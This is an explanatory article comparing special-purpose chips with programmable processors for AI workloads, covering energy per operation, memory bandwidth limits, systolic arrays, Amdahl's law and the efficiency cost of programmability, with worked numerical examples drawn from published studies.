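# Special-purpose hardware and general-purpose software in AI: speed, cost and the cost of experimentation

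## Hardware and software as two ways to build a computation

An engineer can build a computation as a circuit, where the arrangement of transistors and wires determines the calculation, or write it as a program, a list of instructions stored in memory that a general-purpose machine carries out. A circuit made for one computation performs it quickly and uses little energy. But as Compton and Hauck (2002) point out in *Reconfigurable Computing*, nobody can alter the circuit after fabrication, so changing any part of it requires designing and making a new chip. A program runs more slowly, but an engineer can change it by editing the instructions.

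A general-purpose processor, such as the central processing unit (CPU) of a laptop, is a chip that runs whatever stored program it receives. An accelerator is a chip designed to do one class of computation faster or with less energy than a general-purpose processor. An application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) is a chip designed for one use, and its circuits are fixed once it is made. These categories overlap, since most accelerators for artificial intelligence also run programs of some kind. A more informative distinction is how much of the computation a chip's owner can still change after manufacture.

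### A stored program and a fixed circuit

A general-purpose processor keeps its instructions and its data in the same memory. *Stored program*, a University of Maryland lecture slide, describes instructions as "simply another kind of data". Each instruction is a binary number that encodes a simple operation, such as an addition, and the locations of the values to add.

The processor works through the list in a cycle, which the University of Vermont's *Fetch, decode, execute (repeat!)* describes. A small store called the program counter holds the memory address of the next instruction. In the fetch step, the processor sends that address to memory, receives the instruction, places it in the instruction register and advances the program counter. In the decode step, circuits work out which operation the instruction calls for and on which values. The processor then gets those values, executes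 the operation, stores the result and starts again. Some instructions, called branches, put a different address into the program counter, which lets a program repeat a step or choose between two courses.

A program that calculates w × x + b on a simple processor might need six instructions: load w, load x, multiply, load b, add, and store the result. Only two of the six do arithmetic, but the processor has to fetch and decode all six. Modern processors overlap these steps and handle several instructions at once, but they still have to fetch and decode each one. In exchange for this extra work, the program is easy to change. A programmer who wants w × x − b instead only has to replace the add instruction with a subtract instruction.

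A fixed circuit for the same task consists of a multiplier whose output wires lead into an adder. The three numbers go in as voltages, and after a short delay 23 comes out. The wiring sets the order of operations, so the circuit needs no program counter and has no instructions to decode. If w will always be 5, the circuit can be simpler still. Multiplying a binary number by 5 means shifting its digits two places to the left, which multiplies it by 4, and adding the original number. The shift needs only wires, so one adder replaces the whole multiplier, but changing w to 6 would require a different circuit. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025), a proposal to build a separate chip for each neural network, reports that such constant multipliers reduce the silicon area of a multiply-and-add unit by a factor of 4.85.

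The two approaches also differ in how much circuitry they need. A processor can reuse a single multiplier for all the multiplications in a program of any length, whereas a circuit that gives each multiplication its own multiplier grows with the computation. Whether such a circuit is practical depends on the computation's structure, which is unusually regular in neural networks.

### What neural networks mostly compute

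A neural network passes lists of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, the values that the network has learned, and adds up the products. Written for many inputs at once, this is a matrix multiplication, which NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* describes as a fundamental building block of neural networks. A small case shows the whole procedure. Let the two rows of A hold the weights of a tiny layer, and the two columns of B hold two inputs:

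```
A = | 2  1  3 |     B = | 1  2 |     A × B = | 11  20 |
    | 1  4  2 |         | 3  1 |             | 17  16 |
                        | 2  5 |
```

Each number in the result comes from one row of A and one column of B:

```
2×1 + 1×3 + 3×2 = 11        2×2 + 1×1 + 3×5 = 20
1×1 + 4×3 + 2×2 = 17        1×2 + 4×1 + 2×5 = 16
```

If each sum starts from zero, each of the four results takes three multiply-and-add steps, for a total of twelve. In general, multiplying a matrix with M rows and K columns by one with K rows and N columns takes M × N × K such steps. Engineers usually count the multiplication and the addition separately, which gives 2 × M × N × K operations, or 24 here.

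The four results don't depend on one another, so four multiply-and-add units working side by side finish in three steps instead of twelve. With twelve multipliers, a designer can form all the products at once and then add them up in two rounds. Only the additions within each result have to wait for earlier steps. The sequence of steps is the same whatever the numbers are, so a designer can plan it in advance and build it into the wiring.

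Real networks involve far more of this parallel work. Multiplying two square matrices with 8,192 rows each produces a matrix of about 67 million numbers and takes about 550 billion multiply-and-add steps. A graphics processing unit (GPU), a programmable chip with thousands of parallel arithmetic units, divides the output matrix into rectangular tiles and computes many of them at once.

Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026) count about 1.72 billion multiply-and-add steps per token for the weights of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, with one step for each weight used. Attention, which relates the new token to the earlier ones, adds 1.88 billion more when the text is about 16,000 tokens long. Networks also contain other steps, such as normalisation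 and simple nonlinear functions. In *Domain-Specific Hardware Accelerators*, Dally, Turakhia and Han (2020) argue for keeping a programmable processor around the matrix circuits, partly because networks need such steps and researchers keep inventing new kinds of layer.

### Training, inference and the two phases of a reply

Training sets a model's weights by repeatedly running examples through the network and adjusting the weights to reduce errors. Inference runs the finished model. Because training changes the weights, only a chip built solely for inference can treat them as constants.

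Language model inference has two very different phases, as Ma and Patterson (2026) stress in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*. In prefill, the model processes all the prompt's tokens together. In decode, it produces the answer one token at a time and cannot start on a token until it has produced the previous one. The key-value cache stores intermediate results for all earlier tokens between steps.

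In the small example, B has two columns, so the chip uses each weight in A for two multiplications after fetching it from memory. In the prefill of a 1,000-token prompt, it would use each weight for 1,000. In decode for a single user, there is one column, so the chip fetches each weight for only one multiplication. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can move between memory and the arithmetic units, then limits the chip.

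*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) expresses the limit with a standard formula, the roofline model. A chip's highest speed is the smaller of its peak arithmetic rate and the product of its memory bandwidth and the number of operations the program performs per byte moved. According to NVIDIA, its V100 GPU needs about 139 operations per byte to keep its matrix circuits busy. Multiplying two square matrices with 8,192 rows each involves 2,730 operations per byte. Multiplying a matrix by a single column involves less than one, so the chip's utilisation, the share of its peak arithmetic rate that a real program reaches, stays below one percent. Serving many users together adds columns and raises the number of operations per byte for the weights, but each user's key-value cache must still be read separately.

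A kernel is a small program that performs one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on an accelerator, and a programmer can replace it at any time in the chip's life. Tape-out is when a finished chip design goes to the factory. Before that, according to MLSysBook's *AI Acceleration*, a textbook chapter, engineers write a specification, describe the circuit in a language such as Verilog, translate it into logic gates, and decide where each gate and wire will lie. Until tape-out, the circuit is a set of files that engineers can edit much like software, but afterwards they can change only what the design allows.

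### From programmable to fixed

Chips differ widely in how much they leave open. The table runs roughly from the most programmable to the most fixed.

| Chip | What can still change | What manufacture settles |
|---|---|---|
| CPU | The whole program, with any pattern of branches | The set of instructions |
| GPU | Programs and kernels, which run best when many units do the same operation | The instructions and the shapes of the built-in matrix circuits |
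| FPGA | The circuit, by loading a new configuration | The number and kinds of blocks and wires |
| TPU | The network, its weights and the order of operations | Large matrix circuits and the memory around them |
| Inference-only chip | The weights and, in some designs, the network's structure | Circuits suited only to running finished models |
| Single-model chip | The prompt and a few settings | The network's structure and nearly all its weights |

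Even programmable chips contain fixed circuits. NVIDIA's V100 GPU has an instruction that multiplies two four-by-four matrices and adds the result to a third. Dally and colleagues count this as 128 operations for one instruction fetch and decode. The circuit that executes the instruction is as fixed as an ASIC, but a programmer decides when to use it.

The field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can rewire after manufacture, is the hardest to place in this order. Its basic element is a lookup table, a small memory that stores the output for every combination of inputs. Compton and Hauck give the example of a table with three inputs, which stores eight bits. It acts as an AND gate if it stores a 1 only for the input 111, and as an OR gate if it stores a 1 for every input except 000. (Their text calls the second case a NAND, but a NAND has its only 0 at 111.) Other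 stored bits connect or disconnect the wires between tables. This makes an FPGA more changeable than a CPU, whose wiring is fixed, but the switches and tables take up chip area, and designing a circuit takes longer than writing a program. FPGAs also contain fixed parts, and *Model Compression and Hardware-Aware Acceleration for Deep Learning on FPGAs* (2026) lists dedicated multiply-and-add units among the standard blocks.

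Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) are ASICs with circuits specialised for matrix multiplication. They train and run many different networks, which are supplied as software, so MLSysBook goes too far when it describes ASICs as chips for a single task and gives the TPU as an example.

Chips that only run language models vary widely in how much of the model is fixed in hardware. Some can load any model that fits in their memory. Manohararajah and Thangarasa propose a chip, not yet manufactured, that builds one model's architecture (the number and shape of its layers) into the circuits but leaves the weights loadable. New weights for the same architecture then require a training run but no new chip.

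A single-model chip fixes the weights too. *Physical Foundation Models* (2026) traces this idea back to the 1980s, and the startup Taalas now offers such a chip for one 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama model. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* confirms that the chip runs no other model. In the company's announcement, *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Bajic says users can still set how much text the model takes in and can add low-rank adapters, small extra matrices that adjust the effect of the fixed weights.

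Even when a model's weights are built into a chip's metal wiring, they can be partly separate from the rest of the chip. In *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) propose encoding the weights in the upper layers of wiring, so that a new set of weights would reuse 60 of the roughly 70 masks, the stencils that print a chip's layers. They estimate that developing such an update would cost about a quarter as much as developing the first version. They also argue that such a chip is still general-purpose, because one language model can translate, summarise or write code depending on its prompt. The chip can do many tasks, but its usefulness depends on people continuing to want that particular model.

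### What "better" can mean

Latency is the time that a user waits for a result. For language models, Ma and Patterson distinguish the time to the first token from the time to the complete answer. Throughput is the total work that a chip finishes per second, for all users together. The two can move in opposite directions, as Manohararajah and Thangarasa found when they ran Qwen3-1.7B on one NVIDIA B300 GPU:

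| Users served together | Time between a user's tokens | Tokens per second, all users | Power | Tokens per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.15 ms | 445 | 461 W | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2.95 ms | 1,284 | 623 W | 2.2 |
| 16 | 6.35 ms | 2,346 | 869 W | 2.9 |

With sixteen users, the GPU did five times as much work per second, but each user waited three times as long for a token. These measurements come from two employees of Exstill, a company designing a rival chip, who used standard serving software without tuning it. They estimate that careful tuning would remove about half of the GPU's disadvantage against their design. Tuning would not eliminate the trade-off between latency and throughput, which comes from sharing the chip.

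Work per watt is throughput divided by power, or tokens per joule for a language model. In this test it nearly tripled while power draw almost doubled, so a chip can use less energy per token and still need a larger electricity supply.

The running cost per unit of work includes electricity, cooling, the building and a share of the chip's purchase price. At the sixteen-user setting, a million tokens take about a tenth of a kilowatt-hour, which costs about one cent at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. A chip that does twice as much work per watt could therefore cost more to run if its purchase price is high enough. That price depends partly on silicon area, and a GPU's buyer pays for general-purpose circuits that are idle during a matrix multiplication.

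Development cost is the one-off cost of designing a chip, verifying it and preparing it for manufacture. It is the same whether the maker produces a hundred chips or a million, so how much it adds to the price of each chip depends on how many the maker sells.

Learning whether a new idea works can take a researcher a lot of time and money, even on hardware with low running costs. Dally and colleagues programmed a method for comparing gene sequences on a GPU in one day. The same method took them two months on an FPGA, where it did four times as much work per watt. Turning the FPGA design into an ASIC improved that figure by another factor of 16, but the ASIC was expensive to develop and its circuit could no longer be changed. A geneticist could have a different method running on the GPU the next day, but would need another tape-out to run it on an ASIC.

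## Why specialised circuits are faster and use less energy

A chip's speed depends on how much energy each operation takes. Power is the energy per operation multiplied by the number of operations per second, and every chip has a limit on the power it can draw. *Understanding Sources of Inefficiency in General-Purpose Chips* (Hameed, Qadeer and colleagues, 2011) puts that limit at 1 watt for a phone chip and 100 watts for a server processor. Once a design reaches its limit, it can do more work per second only if each operation uses less energy. Halving the dimensions of transistors used to cut the energy of a switching step by a factor of eight, but newer manufacturing processes save much less.

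Dally and colleagues list four sources of gain from specialised circuits: operations built for the task, parallelism, small memories close to the arithmetic, and less instruction overhead. How much each one matters depends on how much energy the individual operations use.

### What an operation costs

Engineers measure energy on this scale in picojoules (pJ), which are trillionths of a joule. Many papers rely on figures that Mark Horowitz, a chip designer at Stanford University, published in 2014 for chips with 45-nanometre technology. (A lower number of nanometres means a newer process with smaller transistors.) *Quantized Neural Networks* (2016) and Sze's slides for the US National Academies both reproduce them:

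| Operation | Energy | Relative to a 32-bit integer addition |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit integer addition | 0.03 pJ | 0.3 |
| 32-bit integer addition | 0.1 pJ | 1 |
| 8-bit integer multiplication | 0.2 pJ | 2 |
| 32-bit floating-point addition | 0.9 pJ | 9 |
| 32-bit floating-point multiplication | 3.7 pJ | 37 |
| Reading 32 bits from an 8-kilobyte memory on the chip | 5 pJ | 50 |
| Reading 32 bits from DRAM, the large memory outside the processor | 640 pJ | 6,400 |

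Floating-point numbers have a movable decimal point, which lets them cover a wide range but makes their circuits larger.

These values are rough. *Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System Optimization in the Dark Silicon Era* (2016), also for 45 nanometres, gives 0.18 pJ for a 16-bit addition, while Horowitz gives 0.05 pJ. In both sources, a DRAM access uses thousands of times as much energy as a 16-bit addition, about 3,600 times by the 2016 paper's figures and about 12,800 times by Horowitz's.

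Reading memory still takes far more energy than arithmetic on newer manufacturing processes. According to *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026), the energy of arithmetic fell about threefold between 45 and 7 nanometres, while reading 64 bits from ordinary DRAM stayed at about 1,300 pJ. High-bandwidth memory, which stacks DRAM chips next to the processor, brought a 6.3-fold improvement over the same period, compared with 1.3- to 2.4-fold for memory on the chip, according to *#10 Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google's TPUv4i* (2021), the blogger kevins981's notes on a paper by Google's chip designers. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) estimates that a 16-bit floating-point operation takes about 0.15 pJ and a DRAM read about 5 pJ per bit. At those rates, fetching one 16-bit number takes about 80 pJ, over 500 times as much as the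 operation that uses it.

Specialised circuits owe much of their advantage to moving data shorter distances. Sending a bit across one millimetre of chip takes about 0.1 pJ, according to Dally's slides *Energy Efficiency and AI Hardware* (2023). Adding takes about 0.001 pJ per bit, so moving two numbers to an adder takes more energy than adding them unless they are already within about ten micrometres of it.

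### The overhead of instructions

Horowitz's tables of the energy used by arithmetic and memory leave out the energy used to process each instruction. Hameed and colleagues, including Horowitz, put this at about 140 pJ on a simple processor with older 90-nanometre technology, in which an 8-bit addition takes between 0.2 and 0.5 pJ. *Domain-Specific Architectures* (2019), a chapter in Hennessy and Patterson's textbook on computer architecture, gives a similar overhead of 125 pJ.

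Faster general-purpose processors waste even more energy. They predict which way a branch will go, start the likely instructions early and reorder them to keep the arithmetic units busy. Dally and colleagues report that a 32-bit addition instruction on one such processor, the ARM A-15, takes over 250 pJ, about 4,000 times the 0.063 pJ of the addition itself. Overhead accounts for more than 90 percent of the energy on a simple processor and more than 99.9 percent on a complex one.

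A fixed circuit has no instructions to fetch, but this explains only part of its advantage. Hameed and colleagues tested this by converting a general-purpose processor into a specialised one in stages and measuring what each stage saved.

### Turning a processor into a video encoder

The task was to compress high-definition video in the H.264 format. An encoder cuts each frame into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and searches for a similar block in an earlier frame, so that it can store the movement instead of the picture. It then refines the match to a quarter of a pixel, predicts some blocks from their neighbours, and packs the result into as few bits as possible. On the starting system, a chip with four simple processors, the search and the refinement used 92 percent of the energy, and the final packing step used 1.7 percent.

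This system executed about 8.6 billion instructions per frame, using 1.2 joules at 140 pJ per instruction. An ASIC for the same job used about 500 times less energy. The size of the gap was not due to inefficient reference software. Intel's heavily optimised encoder, running on a Pentium 4 and scaled to the same picture size, needed 2,023 millijoules per frame against the ASIC's 4, even though it took shortcuts that made its compression 20 percent less efficient.

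Hameed and colleagues calculated that eliminating instruction fetch and decode would have improved the processor's energy efficiency by less than a third. Eliminating everything except the arithmetic units would have improved it 20-fold, but the processor would still have used 25 times as much energy as the specialised circuit. Much of the processor's arithmetic went into finding addresses and shifting data, which a circuit with the right wiring doesn't have to do.

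They then added improvements that would help many programs. SIMD (single instruction, multiple data) units apply one instruction to a row of numbers, here 8 to 18 at a time. Longer instructions started two or three operations per cycle, and fused instructions combined common sequences into one. The movement searches ran 15 and 30 times faster, but the packing step, where each decision depends on the last, ran only 10 percent faster. Overall, energy use fell by a factor of 10. About 90 percent of the remaining energy still went to overhead, because adding two 8-bit numbers takes so little energy that even a row of additions uses less than the instruction that controls it.

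In the last stage, they built units for individual parts of the encoder. The unit for the first movement search compares 256 pairs of pixels in one cycle and immediately adds up the differences. Special registers supply all the pixels at once and can shift the whole picture by one position in any direction, so the processor no longer reloads pixels to test a new alignment. This made the search 200 to 300 times more efficient than on the original system. The unit for the refinement search passes pixels along a short chain of registers into a six-input multiplier and adder. For the packing step, they rewrote the algorithm as well, replacing an inner loop of unpredictable length with a fixed sequence, and cut the step's energy use by a factor of 8.

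| Version | Energy saving over the original | Remaining gap to the ASIC |
|---|---|---|
| Four simple processors | 1× | 500× |
| With generally useful parallel units | 10× | 50× |
| With units for each part of the encoder | 160× | 3× |

The final version matched the ASIC's speed in a similar chip area. It was still a processor, so a programmer could change the algorithm around the special units. But it needed two or three such units for each part of the encoder, and Hameed and colleagues concede that some readers might call this building an ASIC inside a processor.

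They also chose a task with a very large efficiency gap between specialised and general-purpose hardware. Video encoding consists of tiny integer operations, which use very little energy compared with the processor's overhead. Floating-point operations use about ten times as much energy, so a processor that performs ten at once comes close to the best possible efficiency. Programs that use most of their energy on memory also gain little from custom arithmetic. Neural networks can gain a lot or a little, depending on the size of their numbers and how often they reuse their data.

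### Many operations at once

Removing overhead also makes each unit smaller, which leaves room for more of them. Dally and colleagues separate the two effects in Darwin, their accelerator for comparing gene sequences. On an Intel Xeon processor, one step of the comparison takes about 35 arithmetic and logical operations and 15 memory operations, which together need 37 cycles and 81,000 pJ. Darwin's circuit does the same step in one cycle and uses 3.1 pJ. The calculation uses only 0.3 pJ of this, and storing a four-bit result uses the rest.

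The special operation makes each unit 37 times faster, counted in cycles. Darwin has 4,096 units that are busy 98.5 percent of the time, which multiplies the speed by another 4,034, for a total of about 150,000. The comparison favours the accelerator, since the Xeon program did not use SIMD instructions and the figure compares thousands of units with one processor. Still, most of the speedup comes from parallelism, while nearly all the energy saving comes from the special operation.

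Parallel units help only if they rarely wait for one another. Each of Darwin's units passes results to its neighbour and writes to its own small memory. If all 4,096 units had to share the DRAM, most would be idle.

### Smaller numbers

In Horowitz's figures, a 32-bit floating-point multiplication and addition together use 4.6 pJ, while the 8-bit integer versions use 0.23 pJ, one-twentieth as much. A multiplier combines every digit of one number with every digit of the other, so halving the length of both numbers removes about three-quarters of its circuitry. Shorter numbers also take up less memory and need fewer wires.

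Neural networks tolerate low-precision numbers better than most programs, within limits. *Quantized Neural Networks* reduced weights and intermediate values to one bit each, so that a single logic gate can perform a multiplication. On an FPGA, a 32-bit floating-point multiplier takes up about 200 of the chip's basic blocks, while a one-bit multiplier takes up one. But accuracy fell. The top-ranked answer from AlexNet, an image-recognition network, was correct for 56.6 percent of images at full precision and 41.8 percent with one-bit numbers. Using two bits for the intermediate values raised this to 51 percent.

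Software on a GPU can achieve part of this gain. The same paper packed 32 one-bit values into each 32-bit register and processed them together. Three instructions taking six cycles replaced 32 multiply-and-add steps, a theoretical speed-up of 5.3 times. The resulting kernel ran 3.4 times faster than NVIDIA's matrix library. A specialised circuit would have gained more, but the software version let researchers test the idea without making a chip.

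Some number formats need new circuits. Dally's slides describe an experimental chip that stores numbers in four bits and gives every group of 64 its own scale factor, so that a few large values don't cause all the small ones to round to zero. The language model BERT-Base lost 80 of its 87.5 points on a reading test when each matrix had a single scale factor, but only 0.7 points when each group had its own. With this per-group format, the chip did more than twice as much work per joule as it did with eight-bit numbers. The chip applies the scale factors inside its arithmetic circuit, which avoids the extra instructions needed to apply thousands of them in software.

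### Local memory and reuse

A cache, the usual small memory on a general-purpose processor, keeps data that the program is likely to need again. On every request, it must check whether it holds the data for that address. An accelerator's designer knows the order of the requests in advance and can instead use a scratchpad, a plain memory that software fills directly. *Domain-Specific Architectures* puts the energy use of a typical cache at 2.5 times that of a scratchpad of the same size.

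Avoiding DRAM altogether saves more energy. Dally and colleagues describe EIE, an accelerator for networks from which researchers had removed 70 to 90 percent of the weights. It stores each remaining weight as a four-bit code that points to one of 16 shared values, and it records the distances between the remaining weights. This shrinks a network about 30-fold, enough for most networks of the time to fit on the chip, where a read takes about a hundredth as much energy as a read from DRAM. A general-purpose processor would need so many instructions to locate the weights from these distances that the method helps there only when fewer than one weight in a hundred remains.

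Storing the weights on the chip leaves little room for arithmetic. In EIE, memory covers 93 percent of the silicon area and accounts for 60 percent of the power. Networks have also become too large for this approach. A language model with 8 billion weights needs 4 gigabytes even at four bits per weight, far more than the on-chip memory of an ordinary processor. A chip that has to fetch weights from external memory should use each one as many times as possible per fetch.

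### A systolic array, cycle by cycle

A systolic array is a grid of multiply-and-add units that pass numbers directly to their neighbours. *Domain-Specific Architectures* describes a version in which each unit holds one weight. Inputs enter at the top and move down one row per cycle, while partial sums move one column to the right.

Take a grid of two by two that multiplies these matrices:

```
weights = | 2  1 |     inputs = | 1  4 |     result = |  5  10 |
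          | 1  4 |              | 3  2 |              | 13  12 |
```

Each column of the second matrix is one input. The first is (1, 3) and the second is (4, 2). The top number of each input goes into the left column of the grid, and the bottom number goes into the right column one cycle later, so that each number arrives at the same time as the partial sum its product is added to.

| Cycle | Top left, weight 2 | Top right, weight 1 | Bottom left, weight 1 | Bottom right, weight 4 |
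|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2×1 = 2 | idle | idle | idle |
| 2 | 2×4 = 8 | 2 + 1×3 = **5** | 1×1 = 1 | idle |
| 3 | idle | 8 + 1×2 = **10** | 1×4 = 4 | 1 + 4×3 = **13** |
| 4 | idle | idle | idle | 4 + 4×2 = **12** |

In cycle 1, the top left unit multiplies its weight by the 1 from the first input. In cycle 2, it sends the product, 2, to the right and the input, 1, down. The top right unit adds 1×3 to the 2, which gives the first result, 5. Meanwhile, the bottom left unit starts on the second row of weights, and the top left unit takes in the 4 from the second input. In cycle 3, the top right and bottom right units complete 10 and 13, and the last result, 12, follows in cycle 4.

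The grid reads four weights and four inputs from memory and does eight multiply-and-add steps with them. A processor that fetched both factors for every step would need 16 reads instead of eight, and would also have to store the partial sums between steps. The saving grows with the size of the grid. In a 256-by-256 array, the size used in Google's first TPU, each input is used in 256 multiplications.

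The units were busy for only half of the 16 slots, because the grid takes time to fill and empty. A longer stream of inputs reduces the share of idle time. With N inputs, a grid with n rows and n columns takes N + 2n − 2 cycles, and its units are busy for an average of N of them, so the small grid would be busy 98 percent of the time with 100 inputs. A 256 by 256 grid that had to empty after a single input would be busy 0.2 percent of the time.

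The array's fixed shape can also waste work. *Domain-Specific Architectures* gives the example of a weight matrix with 600 rows and columns. A 256 by 256 array covers it in nine pieces and finishes in 18 microseconds. A 512 by 512 array needs only four pieces, but each takes four times as long, so it finishes in 32 microseconds. Much of the larger array does no useful work.

### Amdahl's law

An accelerator speeds up only the part of a program that runs on it. Let p be that part's share of the original running time, and s the factor by which the accelerator speeds it up. The rest still takes 1 − p, and the accelerated part now takes p/s. The speed-up of the whole program, which engineers call Amdahl's law, is therefore

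```
speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)
```

If an accelerator handles 95 percent of the work and does it 30 times faster, the overall speedup is 1 / (0.05 + 0.95/30), or about 12. Making the accelerator 100 times faster instead of 30 raises the overall speedup to about 17. Even an infinitely fast accelerator could not raise it above 20, because the remaining 5 percent of the work would still take as long as before.

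The same limit applies when the speed comes from adding parallel units. Hennessy (2020) plots Amdahl's law for chips with up to 64 processor cores. If 8 percent of a program has to run on one core, 64 cores run the program only about 11 times faster than a single core does.

The same arithmetic applies to energy, which explains why Hameed and colleagues worked so hard on the packing step of their video encoder. That step used 1.7 percent of the original energy, so if they had left it unchanged, the encoder's energy use could not have fallen by more than a factor of 59, however good the other units were. Cutting the step's energy to an eighth raised that limit to about 470, and the encoder's energy use fell by a factor of 160.

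A specialised circuit cannot always do much to speed up the slowest part of a program. The usual software for gene sequences spends most of its time searching for promising positions, which requires scattered reads from DRAM, and relatively little comparing the sequences in detail. Dally and colleagues calculate that special hardware would have made this algorithm only four or five times faster, because memory bandwidth limits the search. They therefore changed the algorithm for their system, Darwin, which does 200 times less work in the search, accepts 560 times as many candidate positions, and uses a very fast circuit to compare the sequences at those positions. This made the program over 200 times faster at equal or better sensitivity. On an ordinary processor, the extra comparisons would have taken far too long.

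### When memory sets the speed

The roofline formula shows how memory limits a chip in a similar way:

```
speed = min(peak arithmetic rate, memory bandwidth × operations per byte)
```

The limit on speed, plotted against operations per byte, rises in a straight line and then turns flat, like the outline of a roof. On the sloped part, memory supplies data too slowly to keep the arithmetic units busy, so adding more units doesn't increase speed, while on the flat part memory keeps up and only faster arithmetic helps.

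A chip with a peak of 1,000 trillion operations per second and a memory bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second can reach its peak only if the program performs at least 1,000 / 4.8, or about 208, operations per byte moved to or from memory. A program that performs 50 operations per byte can reach at most 240 trillion operations per second, about a quarter of the peak. A program that performs 500 can in principle reach the peak.

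Decoding for a single user takes few operations per byte read from memory, so memory bandwidth limits its speed. A model with 8 billion 16-bit weights takes up 16 gigabytes, and the chip has to read all of the weights to produce each token. At 4.8 terabytes per second, it can produce at most 4,800 / 16 = 300 tokens per second, before counting the key-value cache. Each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition, so a token takes 16 billion operations, or one per byte. The arithmetic units could handle 62,500 tokens per second without the memory limit, so they are idle more than 99 percent of the time.

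A chip that could do ten times as much arithmetic would still be limited to 300. Storing the weights in eight bits raises the limit to 600, and storing them in four bits raises it to 1,200, on both programmable and specialised chips. Serving several users together also raises the total.

Reading the data also takes far more energy than the arithmetic. Based on figures from *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, reading 16 gigabytes from DRAM takes about 0.64 joules, while 16 billion 16-bit operations take about 0.0024 joules. Eliminating the energy used for arithmetic would therefore save less than half a percent of the total. IEEE Solid-State Circuits Magazine (2015) had already objected that Horowitz's comparison of processors left out the energy used to move data from outside the chip, and that including it would reduce the predicted efficiency.

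A better memory system can therefore improve performance more than a better multiplier. Google's engineers calculated that four times the memory bandwidth would have made the first TPU three times faster on average. Dally's slides show a similar estimate for an NVIDIA Hopper GPU running a language model with 20 billion weights. With ten times its normal bandwidth, the GPU would produce 8.9 times as many tokens if every user had to receive one within 20 milliseconds. The gain falls to 3.6 times with very large groups of users, because the GPU already reuses each weight many times and the speed of arithmetic begins to matter.

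Another approach is to do the arithmetic inside the memory. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* compares a server that uses 3,000 pJ to move data and 10 pJ to compute with a design that computes inside the DRAM. The second design uses 20 pJ to compute but only 150 pJ to move data, for a total of 170 pJ instead of 3,010 pJ. Some chips go further and build the weights into the circuit, which removes the need to read them from DRAM.

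### How much programmability costs

Parallelism, small numbers and local memory don't strictly require a circuit that nobody can reprogram. A programmable chip could have them too, as long as each instruction started enough work to spread its cost. Dally puts the overhead of an instruction on a GPU, including fetching its data, at 30 pJ in 45-nanometre technology. Its share of the total depends on how much arithmetic the instruction performs:

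| Instruction | Energy for arithmetic | Overhead's share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| One multiply-and-add | 1.5 pJ | 95% |
| Product of two four-number rows | 6 pJ | 83% |
| 16-bit matrix multiplication, 128 operations | 110 pJ | 21% |
| 8-bit matrix multiplication, 1,024 operations | 160 pJ | 16% |

From similar figures, Dally and colleagues conclude that a dedicated chip could be at most 23 percent more efficient than a GPU at the 16-bit matrix multiplication itself, and at most 13 percent at the 8-bit one. Dally is NVIDIA's chief scientist, so he has an interest in this conclusion. He and his colleagues do acknowledge that the percentages leave out two differences: a dedicated chip may move its data more efficiently, and it doesn't need a GPU's general-purpose circuits.

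Nowatzki, Gangadhar and colleagues (2016), in *Pushing the Limits of Accelerator Efficiency While Retaining Programmability*, make the broader case. The group, from the University of Wisconsin-Madison and the chip company Qualcomm, designed a programmable accelerator out of many tiny processor cores. Each core controls a grid of arithmetic units whose connections software can change, a scratchpad, and a circuit that fetches data from memory in the background. They provisioned one version for each of four published accelerators, with enough units to match its speed, and compared the area and power:

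| Accelerator matched | Task | Area of the programmable design | Power of the programmable design |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPU | Small neural networks | 1.2× | 2.0× |
| Convolution Engine | Image processing | 1.7× | 3.6× |
| Q100 | Database queries | 0.5× | 0.6× |
| DianNao | Deep neural networks | 3.8× | 4.1× |

All four versions were between 10 and 150 times faster than a conventional processor core, mostly because of parallelism. A single programmable design that could do all four jobs, one at a time, needed 0.6 times the area of the four accelerators combined but 2.5 times the power. With the unusually large database accelerator left out of the comparison, the programmable design needed 2.7 times the area.

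Nowatzki and colleagues also argue that even if a programmable accelerator draws four times the power of a fixed one, the difference hardly matters. In their example, a computer spends half its time on work that the accelerator can do ten times faster. The processor and the rest of the system draw 5 watts each, and the programmable accelerator draws half a watt. Replacing it with a fixed accelerator that used no power would save less than 0.5 percent of the energy.

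That result depends on the accelerator accounting for a small share of the machine's energy use. Suppose instead that a fixed accelerator runs all the time and draws 5 watts, as much as the rest of the system. Replacing it with a programmable one that draws four times as much power would raise the total from 10 watts to 25 for the same work. A server full of AI chips is much closer to this case than to the one in the study.

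The worst result in the table was for deep neural networks. The adjustable wiring between the arithmetic units dominated the area and power there, because the units handled only 16-bit numbers and were small. Hameed and colleagues had found the same problem with video, and smaller number formats make it worse. Nowatzki and colleagues modelled the chip but did not build it or write a compiler for it, although they say they favoured the fixed accelerators wherever they had to make assumptions.

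Two computers built to simulate electronic circuits, both described by Dally and colleagues, give the idea some support. The MSE, with hardware fixed for each stage of the simulation, was about 300 times faster than a general-purpose computer of its day. MARS, which used one kind of programmable unit for every stage, was about 200 times faster than a somewhat later computer. MARS doubled in speed over several years as programmers improved its software, and it could also run other tasks, such as speech recognition. Most of its area was memory, so replacing the programmable units with smaller fixed ones would have saved little area.

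For neural networks, Dally and colleagues compared an NVIDIA T4 GPU, which has matrix instructions, with Habana's dedicated chip, Goya. On an image-recognition network, the GPU processed 70.6 images per second per watt and Goya processed 150. The two chips do almost the same amount of arithmetic per watt, and Dally and colleagues attribute the difference to Goya's more energy-efficient type of DRAM. In the earlier gene comparison, for which the GPU had no special instruction, the ASIC was 64 times as efficient as the GPU. They estimate that a GPU could match the ASIC with a single new instruction for the comparison step. But that instruction would also be a fixed circuit, which NVIDIA would have to design for a known algorithm and include before tape-out.

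## What a new chip costs and when it pays back

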